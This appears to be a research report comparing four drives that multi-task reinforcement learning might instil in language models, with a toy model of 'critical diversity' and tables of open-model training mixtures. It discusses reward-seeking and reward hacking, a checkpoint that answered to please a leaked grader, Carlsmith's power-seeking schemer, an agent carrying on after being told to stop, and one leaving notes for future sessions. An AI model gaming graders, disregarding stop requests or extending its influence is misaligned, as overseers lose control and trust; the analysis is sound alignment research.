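# What single drive could training on many tasks instil? Task completion, grader approval, user intent and world outcomes compared

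## Background: graded tasks and four things a model might be aiming at

Large language models go through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into something that answers questions, writes software and follows instructions. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers do this with many kinds of task at once, from mathematics to conversation. The training mixture is the whole set of tasks, prompts and grading methods.

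Scores shape what a model does on these tasks but do not determine what it is aiming at. Training might instil many separate habits, each fitted to one sort of task, or one drive that serves for all of them. A drive is a disposition, across many kinds of task, to choose actions because of what the model expects them to lead to. The word describes a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. The four main candidates for such a drive are completing the task as its instructions state it, winning the grader's approval, serving what the user intends, and bringing about some state of the world.

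### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat. The thermostat measures the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many rounds, the choices that led to reward become more likely, and the thermostat settles on a rule such as "on below 70, off otherwise". Reward produced this rule, but the rule depends only on the temperature, and a thermostat is too simple to represent a grader. A language model's pretraining includes text about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning, so the model could learn to aim at reward or a grader's approval.

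The loop for a language model starts when the training process draws a prompt from the mixture. The model then responds, perhaps with a paragraph, perhaps with a long series of actions such as opening files and running programs. A grader returns a number, and an update changes the model's internal weights. Many current methods compare several attempts at the same prompt. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, defines the "advantage" of an attempt as its score minus the average score of its group:

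A_i = r(x, y_i) − mean(r(x, y_1), …, r(x, y_G))

Here x is the prompt, y_i is one of G responses to it, and r is the grader's score. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass. The average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one an advantage of −0.25. The update raises the probability of everything in the passing attempts, including steps that contributed nothing, and lowers the probability of everything in the failing ones. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the Olmo developers drop the group.

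The formula has no term for the reason behind an action. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the better-scoring text. If two different aims would have produced the same text, the score would be the same for both.

### What does the grading

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, divides rewards into two types. A verifiable reward comes from a deterministic program that checks whether the answer matches or the tests pass. A model-based reward comes from a second model, trained on human preferences or labels to judge how good a response is. The book recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. A program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation, and the model in training can find and exploit its errors. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, so developers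 use reward models for it despite this weakness.

*Olmo 3* uses both sorts. For mathematics problems, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For programming problems, a program runs test cases, and the developers tried both rewarding the share of tests passed and rewarding only a full pass. For instruction-following, a set of functions checks each constraint in the prompt, and the reward is 1 only if the response meets every one. For conversation, a second language model scores the response between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

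Rubrics are a more structured way of using a judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each prompt comes with a list of criteria, each with a positive or negative weight. A judge model decides whether the response meets each one, and the weighted verdicts make up the reward. The paper treats a perfect verifier as an unattainable ideal, and it cautions that even agreement with a much stronger judge does not show that a verdict is correct. Grading by program is also limited, because a test suite gives exact answers only for the cases its writer thought of.

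### Episodes, ends and means

An episode is the stretch of behaviour that a score covers. In the simplest case, as Lambert explains, it is one prompt and one response. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines it more generally as a set of actions that share a reward. An episode need not match a transcript. If developers ask a model to write code and then to confess any shortcuts, and they score the confession separately, the confession is its own episode. Work from a dozen transcripts may also feed into one shared score. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) adds that the unit developers label an "episode" may be shorter than the span of consequences that training actually rewards, and that developers can tell only by looking closely at the updates.

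The other distinction is between wanting something for itself, which philosophers call a terminal aim, and wanting it as a means to something else, which they call an instrumental aim. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with plane tickets. People on a plane bought tickets because they wanted to be somewhere else, not because they had an urge to buy tickets. The two kinds of aim can produce the same behaviour until the means stops serving the end.

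This complicates any talk of a model that seeks high scores. The model might want high scores for their own sake, or it might have some other aim that it would lose if low scores led developers to change it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) deliberately counts both as reward-seeking, because its experiments measure behaviour and cannot distinguish the two. Carlsmith keeps them separate, and reserves the word "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a model has an outcome drive and seeks approval as a means to that outcome.

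### One bug, four drives

The owner of a small retailer gives a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs) access to the code that produces the monthly sales report and writes: "Orders from the last day of the month are missing from the sales report. Please fix this." The agent finds a date comparison that stops one day early, changes one line and hands in the patch. Tests that the agent never sees then run on the code. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

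| Drive | What the model aims at | Why the one-line patch serves that aim |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Satisfying the task as its instructions state it | The owner asked for the missing orders to appear, and they now appear |
| Grader approval | Whatever it believes the grader rewards | Tests for this bug will very probably include an order from the last day |
| User intent | What the person giving the instruction wants, including what they left unsaid | The owner wants sales figures that can be relied on |
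| Outcome | A state of the world for its own sake, whether or not anyone asks for it or grades it | Accurate accounts at this firm, if that is the state in question, come about |

The definitions follow a pattern from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* by Mallen and Shlegeris. For any motive X, an X-seeker favours the actions it believes will lead to X. They offer this as a way to predict what a model will do, and do not claim that the network contains anything resembling a motive.

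The research literature usually calls the grader-approval drive reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues distinguish it from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A model that habitually marks difficult tests as "skip" is hacking, but it may not be considering what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may behave well for as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well. Accurate accounts are a benign example of what a model with the outcome drive might aim at. It could aim at almost any state of the world, including one unrelated to retail, provided that fixing the bug looks like a useful step towards it.

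Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, sorts the possible goals of a future AI system in a similar way: the written specification, the developers' intentions, reinforcement itself, and proxies that only correlated with reinforcement during training. The specification and intentions in his list are the developers' own, whereas the retailer's request is a single instruction from a user, but his method still applies. He defines each hypothesis by asking which goal the system would pursue if two of them conflicted.

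In the example as it stands, all four drives lead to the same line of code and the same reward of 1, so a developer who reads the patch cannot tell which drive produced it. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known small-scale case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The researchers could detect the difference only by changing the level, for example by moving the coin.

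### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the person who wrote the hidden tests misunderstood the report, so the tests expect orders from the last day of a month to appear in the following month. An older test in the code contains the same error, which gives the agent grounds to suspect that the hidden tests do too. A model with a grader-approval drive puts the orders in the wrong month and scores 1. A model with any of the other three drives puts them in the right month and scores 0. Those three could still treat the faulty test differently. A model that serves user intent would tell the owner about it, while one that aims at accurate accounts might correct it without asking.

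The update then favours the grader-approval drive. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same general point about their own coding example, where a model motivated to pass correct tests gets less than the maximum reward whenever it could score higher by passing erroneous tests as well. The older test matters because it gives the model a clue to the error. Without a clue, all four drives would produce the correct patch and fail, so training would favour none of them. The pressure towards grader approval therefore depends on how often graders are wrong in ways that a model can detect.

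Models do sometimes act on such clues. Højmark and colleagues describe a late training checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number and also shown what looked like stray data from a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the grader-approval drive and the plain instruction can lead to different answers in a real system.

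In another version of the case, the tests are correct again but the instruction is careless. The owner, in a hurry, writes "Remove the date filter from the sales report." Removing it would bring back the missing orders, along with every other order the firm has ever taken. A model that aims at the task as written removes the filter. One that aims at the owner's intent corrects the filter instead and explains why it departed from the request. A model that aims at accurate accounts makes the same correction, so this case does not separate the user-intent and outcome drives. What a model that aims at grader approval does depends on which grader it expects. Tests that check monthly totals favour the correction, while a judge who scores whether the response did what the prompt said favours removal.

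The drives differ in another way if, halfway through the work, the owner writes, "Stop, please, and leave the code as it is." A model with a user-intent drive stops, since that is now what the owner wants. A model with an outcome drive has a reason to carry on, because the accounts will stay wrong if it stops, though it might still stop if it judged that the owner had a better repair in mind. For a model that seeks grader approval, the choice again depends on what it expects. It has a reason to finish if it believes the tests will run regardless, and a reason to stop if it believes a judge will penalise disobedience. It is unclear what a task-completion drive would favour, because stopping completes the task if "the task" includes every instruction so far, but the stop message is an obstacle if the drive is aimed at the original request. The definition allows both readings, and which one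 training would instil is an empirical question.

In the last case, the agent discovers that it can edit a file of notes that future coding sessions read before they begin. Nothing it writes there will change today's score. A model that aims only to complete the task as stated has no reason to touch the file. A model that aims to do what the user intends has a reason to write only if the owner would welcome a note, and a reason to ask first if that is uncertain. A model that seeks approval has no use for the file if it cares only about the reward for this episode, but if it also cares about scores in later sessions, it could leave hints about how to satisfy the tests. A model that aims at accurate accounts has the clearest reason to write, because its instructions could help keep the accounts accurate after its session ends. The file would be just as useful to it if its aim were one that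 the owner would reject.

### Subgoals that many aims share

The notes file is a small example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals share certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In the standard illustration, one machine exists to make paperclips and another to make diamonds. Both produce more if they have more energy, matter and computing power, and little if someone switches them off. As a rough threshold, *Instrumental convergence* counts a strategy as convergent if it is part of the best plan for at least 90 per cent of possible goals. The article credits the researcher Steve Omohundro with proposing that resource acquisition is such a strategy. An agent would seek resources because they help it reach its goal, without needing a separate urge to acquire them. The thesis describes a default, and there are exceptions.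 An agent might take only the minimum its task requires if its goals need only bounded effort and it treats side effects as undesirable. Whether the four drives meet the conditions for convergent subgoals therefore depends on details such as how far ahead each would lead a model to plan.

*Physics of RL*, a study of a mathematical toy model, suggests that a single drive to seek reward is more likely to form as training grows more diverse. Assuming a single drive forms at all, we can ask which of the four best fits what training mixtures actually reward, and which would give a model reasons to resist shutdown or gather resources. The answers could be different drives, and one that fits the training data only moderately well would still deserve attention if it led to those convergent subgoals.

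## How training on many tasks could favour one shared drive

Training on many kinds of task can strengthen a drive that helps with all of them more than a habit that helps with only one. Suppose a model has a weak tendency to work out what its grader will check, and this raises its scores a little in both mathematics and programming. Updates from both subjects then strengthen the tendency, while only updates from programming strengthen a habit of looking for date ranges that stop a day early. Each further kind of task can strengthen the tendency more but does little or nothing for the habit.

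*Physics of RL* expresses this reasoning as a small system of equations. The post is about reward-seeking, the grader-approval drive, but its author notes that much of the discussion would apply to any pattern of reasoning that increases reward on a large enough part of training. The drive in the equations below can therefore represent any of the four candidates.

### The argument as equations

The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two classes. In some attempts the drive guides what the language model does. In the rest, the language model relies on local habits, which work on that task and may be useless elsewhere. The expected reward on the task is

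J = p·r + (1 − p)·l

where p is the chance that the drive guides an attempt, r is the average reward when it does, and l is the average reward from local habits.

Training changes p and l. The post writes each as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and l = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The next two equations are a reconstruction from the post's description in words. They assume that training moves x and y in whichever direction raises J fastest:

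dx/dt = α·p(1 − p)(r − l)

dy/dt = β·(1 − p)·l(1 − l)

The constants α and β set how quickly the drive and the habits are learned. In the first equation, the drive spreads only while it earns more than the habits do, and it spreads slowly while it is rare, because training can reinforce only what the language model actually does. The second equation has the habits improving in proportion to 1 − p, the share of attempts that use them. A rare drive may produce better results, but nearly all attempts use the habits, so l can reach r and remove the drive's advantage before the drive has spread.

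Now let training run on N equally rewarding tasks in parallel, each with as much practice as it would have had alone. Transfer, written c, is the fraction of an update on one task that carries over to each of the others. The drive then learns as if α were

α·(1 + (N − 1)c)

and the same factor, with the habits' own value of c, multiplies β. If the drive transfers well and the habits transfer badly, adding tasks speeds up one side of the race and leaves the other where it was.

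### A worked example

Suppose r stays at 0.7, l starts at 0.5 on every task, and α and β both equal 1. The drive transfers fully (c = 1), and the habits do not transfer. At the start, the drive guides 1% of attempts. These values are illustrative, and the results that follow come from this report's arithmetic on the reconstructed equations, not from the post.

On a single task, the drive has almost no chance to spread. At the start, x rises at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002, while y rises at 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.25. The habits therefore improve about 125 times as fast as the drive spreads, and they reach 0.7 before the drive's share has visibly changed. With N tasks, the drive spreads N times as fast, but the habits improve no faster.

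| Number of tasks | Share of attempts the drive guides when the habits catch up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 40% |
| 350 | more than 99.9% |

Two hundred tasks make hardly any difference, but the outcome reverses within the next 150. The change is abrupt because the more often the drive guides an attempt, the more often training can reinforce it and the less practice the habits get.

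The post's term for the turning point is critical diversity, the smallest number of tasks at which the drive dominates after training. In this example it has an exact formula. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives the number of tasks at which p reaches one half just as l reaches 0.7:

N = (1/p₀ − 2 + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)) / 0.339

Here p₀ is the drive's starting probability. The formula gives 303 tasks for a starting probability of 1% and 2,965 for 0.1%. The term 1/p₀ dominates when p₀ is small, so a drive with a tenth of the starting probability needs about ten times as many tasks. This agrees with the post's result that the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

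Holding r at 0.7 makes the example artificial in one respect. The habits could in principle improve to 1, so with unlimited training they would overtake a drive stuck at 0.7. Well above the threshold, this would take an extremely long time. With 350 tasks, the habits end up guiding only about three attempts in ten million, so they get almost no practice. The post avoids the problem by letting the drive's results improve too, in proportion to how often it guides an attempt, with the same ceiling for the drive and the habits.

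### Four quantities for comparing drives

The outcome of the race depends on four quantities, which one could in principle examine for any candidate drive. The table shows the worked example with one quantity changed at a time.

| Quantity | Change to the example | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Original values | 303 |
| Starting probability | Drive starts at 0.1% of attempts, not 1% | 2,965 |
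| Skill advantage, r − l at the start | 0.1 instead of 0.2, with r at 0.6 | 1,265 |
| Ease of learning | Habits learn twice as fast | 605 |
| Transfer | Each habit carries over to other tasks by 0.2% | 766 |

Halving the skill advantage roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, because the drive spreads more slowly and has less time before the habits catch up. In the post's full version, a drive that starts with no advantage can still win if the skills that go with it improve quickly enough to give it one.

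Transfer is the most delicate of the four. If habits carry over to other tasks by more than about 0.33%, a drive that starts at 1% never wins in this example, however many tasks there are. The habits then gain from extra tasks too, so the drive's relative speed levels off below the 303-fold boost it needs. Many useful habits, such as rereading a question or checking a sum, probably carry over far better than that. The figure of 303 tasks therefore illustrates how the argument works when the drive carries over vastly better than the habits do, and isn't a forecast for real training.

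Starting probability matters even more when several drives compete and all of them earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, considers a single task with several possible ways of responding. If a and b are two ways that both earn the highest reward R, the average reward is R̄, and π gives the probability of each, then

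d/dt ln(π_a/π_b) = (R − R̄)(π_a − π_b)

As long as some worse option remains, R is above the average, so whichever of the two starts out more common increases its lead. The same equation holds when a and b are two motives behind identical behaviour. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned motive had identical success rates throughout training but later behaved differently on tasks outside training. When two equally rewarded options started out equally common and each update used a small sample of attempts, chance also led some runs to settle on one option and some on the other.

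Unequal rewards complicate this. Geodesic also simulated a language model that could solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could get full reward every time by cheating. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the language model learned the honest approach first, then switched to cheating with enough further training. A drive with a high starting probability can therefore persist for some time even when another drive would earn more reward, and how long depends on how hard developers train. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that the developers' intended drive could have a high starting probability, because developers can make it very prominent to the model before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic leaves the many-task version of its own model as an open problem.

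### When the tasks differ from one another

Tasks in real training mixtures differ, although treating them as identical simplifies the algebra. *Physics of RL* therefore reports simulations in which each task had its own position in an abstract space, and transfer between two tasks depended on how close they were. Tasks also varied at random in how easily their skills could improve, how good the language model initially was at them, and how often the drive guided an attempt. The simulations covered up to 10,000 tasks in three arrangements, one of them in a 100-dimensional space, with repeat runs using new random values.

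In all three arrangements, a drive that was rarer at the start still needed more tasks. The slopes of the lines were also similar, which the author found interesting but did not explain. The actual numbers of tasks mean little, because the author rescaled each arrangement to bring its critical diversity into a convenient range.

According to the post, more tasks favoured reward-seeking in these simulations as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the local skills. That is a much weaker condition than the lopsided transfer in the worked example. But in the equations for identical tasks, equal transfer speeds up reward-seeking and the local skills alike, so the number of tasks doesn't affect which prevails. The claim that equal transfer is enough therefore rests on the simulations alone. It deserves an independent check, particularly since an AI coding model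 wrote the simulation code.

The post's remaining simplifications include assuming that transfers from different tasks simply add up, that every attempt belongs wholly to the drive or wholly to the habits, and that a single number describes how strongly the drive operates on a task. The post also assumes that practice with local habits never helps the drive. The author considers this unrealistic and says that relaxing it would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since the drive could then draw on skills the habits had already built.

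### What small networks do when tasks multiply

Experiments on a different kind of learning suggest that task variety can push a neural network from many specific solutions to one general solution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on mixtures of simple prediction tasks. In one setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of different balls, and the network must predict the next ball from a series of draws. It can memorise the training urns and infer which one the draws probably came from, or it can predict from the counts of balls drawn so far, which works for any urn.

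The networks behaved as if they had memorised the urns when there were few, and as if they were counting when there were many. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising predicts the training urns better, but it becomes more complex with every urn added, while the counting rule stays the same size. They found the same pattern in two other settings, and a formula built on this trade-off closely predicted the networks' outputs without using their weights.

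Other experiments estimate roughly how many tasks it takes to cause the switch. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), a transformer trained on 32 problems of fitting a line to noisy data did badly on new problems, while one trained on 32,768 matched the standard general method. The threshold lay somewhat below 32,768. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) puts a comparable threshold at about 7,000 in its own setting, and hypothesises that above it the network would never turn to memorising. The figures depend on the task and the network, so neither gives a threshold for a language model.

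At intermediate levels of variety, Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks first learned the general rule, then lost it as continued training made memorisation more advantageous. More training on the same mixture can thus reverse the generalisation that variety produced. The toy model of drives does not capture this reversal because it does not penalise complexity.

Explanations differ for why networks switch from memorising to generalising. A common one is that the network runs out of room to memorise. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found instead that the parts of a small transformer that memorise and the parts that generalise develop largely independently, and that the threshold for the switch depends on how memorisation scales with the number of tasks. Their account resembles the race in the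 toy model, where relative speed also decides the outcome.

All these networks learned by predicting data, not from reward, and they learned a general method rather than an aim. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* makes the same distinction with arithmetic, which presumably carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training on a wide mixture of tasks could give a language model excellent general methods for arithmetic, debugging and argument without giving it any shared drive.

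### How much a shared drive would simplify

The simplicity argument for a single drive is that one aim applied everywhere might take fewer of a network's parameters to represent than a separate motive for each context. Redwood Research gives this as one reason to expect reward-seekers and other systems with one goal across contexts. It also argues that training reinforces widely applicable patterns more.

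It is unclear how much space in the network a single aim would save. Whatever its aim, a coding agent's network still has to store how dates work, where sales reports usually go wrong and how to edit a file. An aim of doing well on every task would replace only the part that directs those skills at the task in hand. If a prompt already triggers the right skill, that part may be very small, and a general rule about doing well could take up more space than it frees. Another comment on the *Physics of RL* post suggests adding a penalty to the equations for this reason. Training would not favour the drive if the local skills would have scored just as well without it.

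A shared drive has a larger advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model that has no habit suited to a new training environment but can work out which actions would score well there. If the model has a general aim, it can use that knowledge at once, and the resulting reward strengthens the aim. They compare this with pretraining, where a model learns both a passage of text and broader rules that help to predict it. The broader rules are strengthened more overall because they apply to more passages. This is perhaps the best reason to expect a general drive, but it applies only while training keeps presenting situations that existing habits do not cover.

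Pressure towards faster responses could work against the pressure towards simplicity. Mallen and Shlegeris note that it could favour context-specific habits, because these fire immediately, whereas working out what a grader wants takes time and text. A model with a single drive might keep such habits as shortcuts and override them only when they would fail. It would then be hard to distinguish from a model that had only the habits.

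### A kludge can score just as well

A kludge is a collection of task-specific habits and motives that together earn as much reward as a single drive would. One part might make the model pass whatever tests it can see when writing code, and another might make it agreeable in conversation. Mallen and Shlegeris also allow for parts that are not aims, such as fixed rules and routine behaviour, each of which only has to correlate with reward in the narrow set of situations where it operates. If the parts fit their situations well enough, reward creates no pressure to replace them.

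Whether a kludge is enough depends on how many different incentives the mixture contains, not how many prompts. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, such as test cases and a fixed reward model. *The behavioral selection model* points out that one motive for each kind could then earn the maximum reward. On this view, four motives might be enough for the Olmo mixture, which is graded in four ways. A mixture with 50,000 programming problems could count as a single task in the toy model if passing the tests is rewarded on all of them, in which case N would be much smaller than the size of the data suggests.

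The toy model does not specify how finely to divide tasks, and the argument for a shared drive depends on that choice. Dividing programming into thousands of tasks raises N, but it also raises the transfer of habits, because a habit that works on every programming problem now applies to thousands of tasks. In the worked example, that kind of transfer stops training from favouring the shared drive.

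Training also may not reach the highest possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris expect even very capable systems to fall short of it, because a model never tries some of the best-scoring behaviours and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. An early penalty might also permanently discourage a model from one way of cheating, even though a subtler version would have scored well. On this path-dependent view, the order of a model's tasks could matter as much as their number, and predictions based only on final scores would be poor.

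A kludge and a drive differ mainly in how they behave after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) argues that a capable reward-seeker has a reason to pursue reward in new ways whenever they become available, whereas a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. The post adds that explaining motivation by reward selection leaves out a system's own reflection on what it is doing, which might turn out to be the dominant cause.

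### Earning reward without aiming at it

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a well-known objection to the idea that training instils a grader-approval drive. He argued that trained systems do not generally come to aim at reward. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and reach for it, and none of those parts has to represent reward. Selecting for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward during training, including the rubbish being in the bin, so high reward alone is no evidence that the robot is seeking reward.

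*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, contains a reply that compares two networks choosing between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A basic network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever. The other network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained by the same method while the rewarded lever changes. Once its weights are fixed, it still switches levers after a few failures. Nothing in the training method specified levers or a reward to look for, but it produced a policy that follows the reward from one lever to the other.

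The second network may be using past rewards only as clues to which lever works, rather than seeking reward for its own sake. But the example does show that changing incentives can make it useful to track which actions are currently rewarded. Variety has a similar effect in the toy model, where the drive's advantage is largest before fixed habits have adapted.

Turner acknowledged a similar possibility in 2022. He noted that when a system trains on a broad range of tasks, every task could reinforce thinking about reward, while only a few would reinforce any task-specific skill. He added that training would select equally strongly for systems that simply cared about doing the rewarded activities. He had also argued that a system would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main aim, but he later withdrew this argument because language models already know the concept from pretraining.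 In the toy model, that knowledge gives the grader-approval drive a starting probability above zero. Turner still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning alone would not produce a system that puts its reward signal above the task.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the other three drives. A robot that cares about rubbish being in bins has an outcome drive, and one that cares about carrying out its instructions has a task-completion drive. Turner's argument is a reason to doubt that the shared drive would be about reward, but it has much less bearing on whether a shared drive would form.

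### What it would take to measure this

Reward-seeking reasoning has appeared in real training without anyone deliberately putting it there, which prompted the toy model in *Physics of RL*. But nobody has measured the four quantities in a frontier training run. *Physics of RL* argues that starting from existing runs would be hopeless, because researchers could not examine any single assumption in enough detail, and proposes smaller experiments in which they set the quantities themselves.

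Researchers would choose a group of tasks on which reasoning about reward helps, then fine-tune a language model to reason this way more often before training begins. They would first train it on each task alone to see whether the reasoning spreads along an S-shaped curve, and whether it spreads faster when the skill advantage is larger. They would then test the trained model on new tasks to measure how far the reasoning and the local skills each carry over. Finally, they would train on increasingly large groups of tasks to check whether the reasoning can spread from a lower starting frequency as the group grows.

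The two transfer measurements would be especially informative. Suppose reasoning about reward carried over fully between tasks, and local skills carried over only one-tenth as well. With the other values from the worked example, the drive would have to guide about 24% of attempts before training began. If it guided a smaller share, no number of additional tasks could make up the difference.

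## What real training mixtures reward, and which drive fits them best

How much training rewards a drive depends on the tasks and graders developers choose. Frontier laboratories do not publish their full training mixtures, but several developers of open models disclose much of theirs. The unpublished mixtures probably contain the same kinds of task, though outsiders can only guess the proportions.

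### What developers put in the mixture

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai, outlines how this kind of training grew. Human feedback helped models follow instructions, and competition problems in mathematics and programming then improved their reasoning. Z.ai went on to train agents to search the web and write code, choosing these tasks because programs can check the results. Ease of grading therefore helps decide what a model trains on, and work that is hard to score probably makes up a smaller share of training than of everyday use.

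*Olmo 3* lists every dataset for two models, a reasoning model (Think) and a conversational one (Instruct). Added up by kind of task, the prompts come to:

| Kind of task | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) |
| Mathematics | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) |
| Programming | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) |
| General chat | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) |
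| Total | 104,869 | 171,950 |

Most of the chat data in the Think mixture probably has reference answers. A third is college-level exam questions with objective answers. Another third comes from the training data of Tülu 3, an earlier open model, and the developers extracted reference answers for it. The last third, which would be about 7% of the whole mixture, comes from people's real conversations with chatbots and probably has no reference answers.

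NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives counts for a larger collection of roughly 350,000 tasks. It includes 135,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and engineering, and 121,000 competition mathematics problems. It also has 49,000 instruction-following tasks, 22,000 programming problems, 12,000 questions about long documents and 9,000 exercises in producing structured data. Fewer than 2,000 tasks involve acting as an agent, in simulated office software or a simulated bank. These counts are a poor guide to how much each domain influences the model, because the developers kept a fixed ratio of domains in every batch. A few hundred office tasks could therefore make up a much larger share of training than of the collection.

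Later recipes put more weight on long agentic work. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on 21 environments (task set-ups with their own graders) at once, then a separate stage in which an agent repairs real software, then one based on human preferences. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a roughly even mix of mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, followed by agentic training with more than 10,000 software-engineering environments. The environments released with Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) include 3,000 software tasks graded by executable tests.

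Some recipes end with a step that has no grader in the usual sense. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained specialist models and merged their abilities into one student. The student writes a response, and the specialist for that domain supplies the probability it would have given each piece of text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. In the first of two rounds, 35% of prompts went to the agentic specialist, 25% to the reasoning specialist, 20% to one trained on human preferences, 15% to one for visual tools and 5% to a frozen copy of the student. In such a recipe, graders influence which drive develops mainly during the specialists' training and the student's own earlier reinforcement learning. The final step copies the specialists' behaviour, whatever aim produced it.

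### What each drive would earn

To compare the four drives, suppose four models have identical skills and differ only in what they aim at. For the outcome drive, we also have to specify the outcome. A model that aimed only for accurate accounts at one firm would have no reason to solve a geometry problem. The table uses correct finished work, which is one outcome broad enough to cover most of a mixture.

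| Task and grader | Task completion | User intent | Outcome: correct work | Grader approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, reference answer | Full reward if the reference is right | Same | Same | Same, and also if the reference is wrong in a way it can guess |
| Code, hidden tests | Full if the tests match the request | Full if they match what the user meant | Full if they accept correct code | Full if it can predict the tests |
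| Constraints, checked by program | Full | Full unless it relaxes a constraint for the user's benefit | Full unless a constraint makes the content wrong | Full, even with poor content |
| Writing, rubric | Misses criteria the prompt leaves unsaid | Meets unsaid criteria that reflect the user's needs | Meets criteria about accuracy | Meets any criterion it can predict |
| Chat, preference model | Loses where a literal answer is unhelpful | High where preferences track the user's needs | Loses where a pleasing error scores better | Highest, including for flattery if the model rewards it |
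| Long agentic work, final state or tests | Full if the check matches the request | Full if the check matches what the user meant | Full if the check accepts correct work | Full, including through loopholes |

The table's last column also describes a model like Carlsmith's schemer, which has an outcome drive but seeks approval as a means.

Mathematics tasks reveal very little about which of the four drives a model has, because a correct answer nearly always satisfies all of them. The structured-data exercises in *Nemotron 3 Nano* reveal more. The model has to summarise a document in a prescribed format, and it earns the reward if the format is right. For simplicity, the developers gave no reward for the content, so a correctly formatted summary full of nonsense earns as much as a faithful one. Training on this task neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking care over the content.

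Grading the final state of the world suits a task-completion drive at least as well as an outcome drive. In the simulated office, for example, a program compares the database after the agent has finished with the database as it should be. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open training recipe, uses about 2,000 tasks of this kind, with a reward of 1 if the final state of a server meets the task's criteria and 0 otherwise. The required state changes with every task, so this grading rewards the agent for producing whatever state the task calls for. An agent that wanted bank cards unblocked, whatever the request, would fail when a customer's card ought to stay blocked.

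Training is most likely to instil the user-intent drive when it uses rubrics and preference models, because these can reward things the prompt doesn't state. *GLM-5* lists misreading the user's intent among the basic errors that its training on general tasks should remove. This training combines fixed rules, trained reward models and language-model judges. The developers found the judges harder to exploit than the reward models, but less consistent in their scores.

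*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors in which the judge misapplies a criterion from those in which the rubric omits something that matters. A misapplied criterion can lower an honest model's reward. An omission usually doesn't, but it lets a model that aims at approval neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. The paper also warns that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the model adapts to it, so the gap between what earns reward and what the user wants may widen during training.

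### How often graders are wrong

Graders can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. *OS-Themis* (2026), which describes a system for grading agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats wrongful acceptance as particularly harmful because training then reinforces the incorrect behaviour. The paper argues that avoiding this is worth missing some successes. In the comparison of the four drives, wrongful rejections matter when the model can tell what the grader would accept instead, and wrongful acceptances matter most when the model can't solve the task honestly but can take a shortcut.

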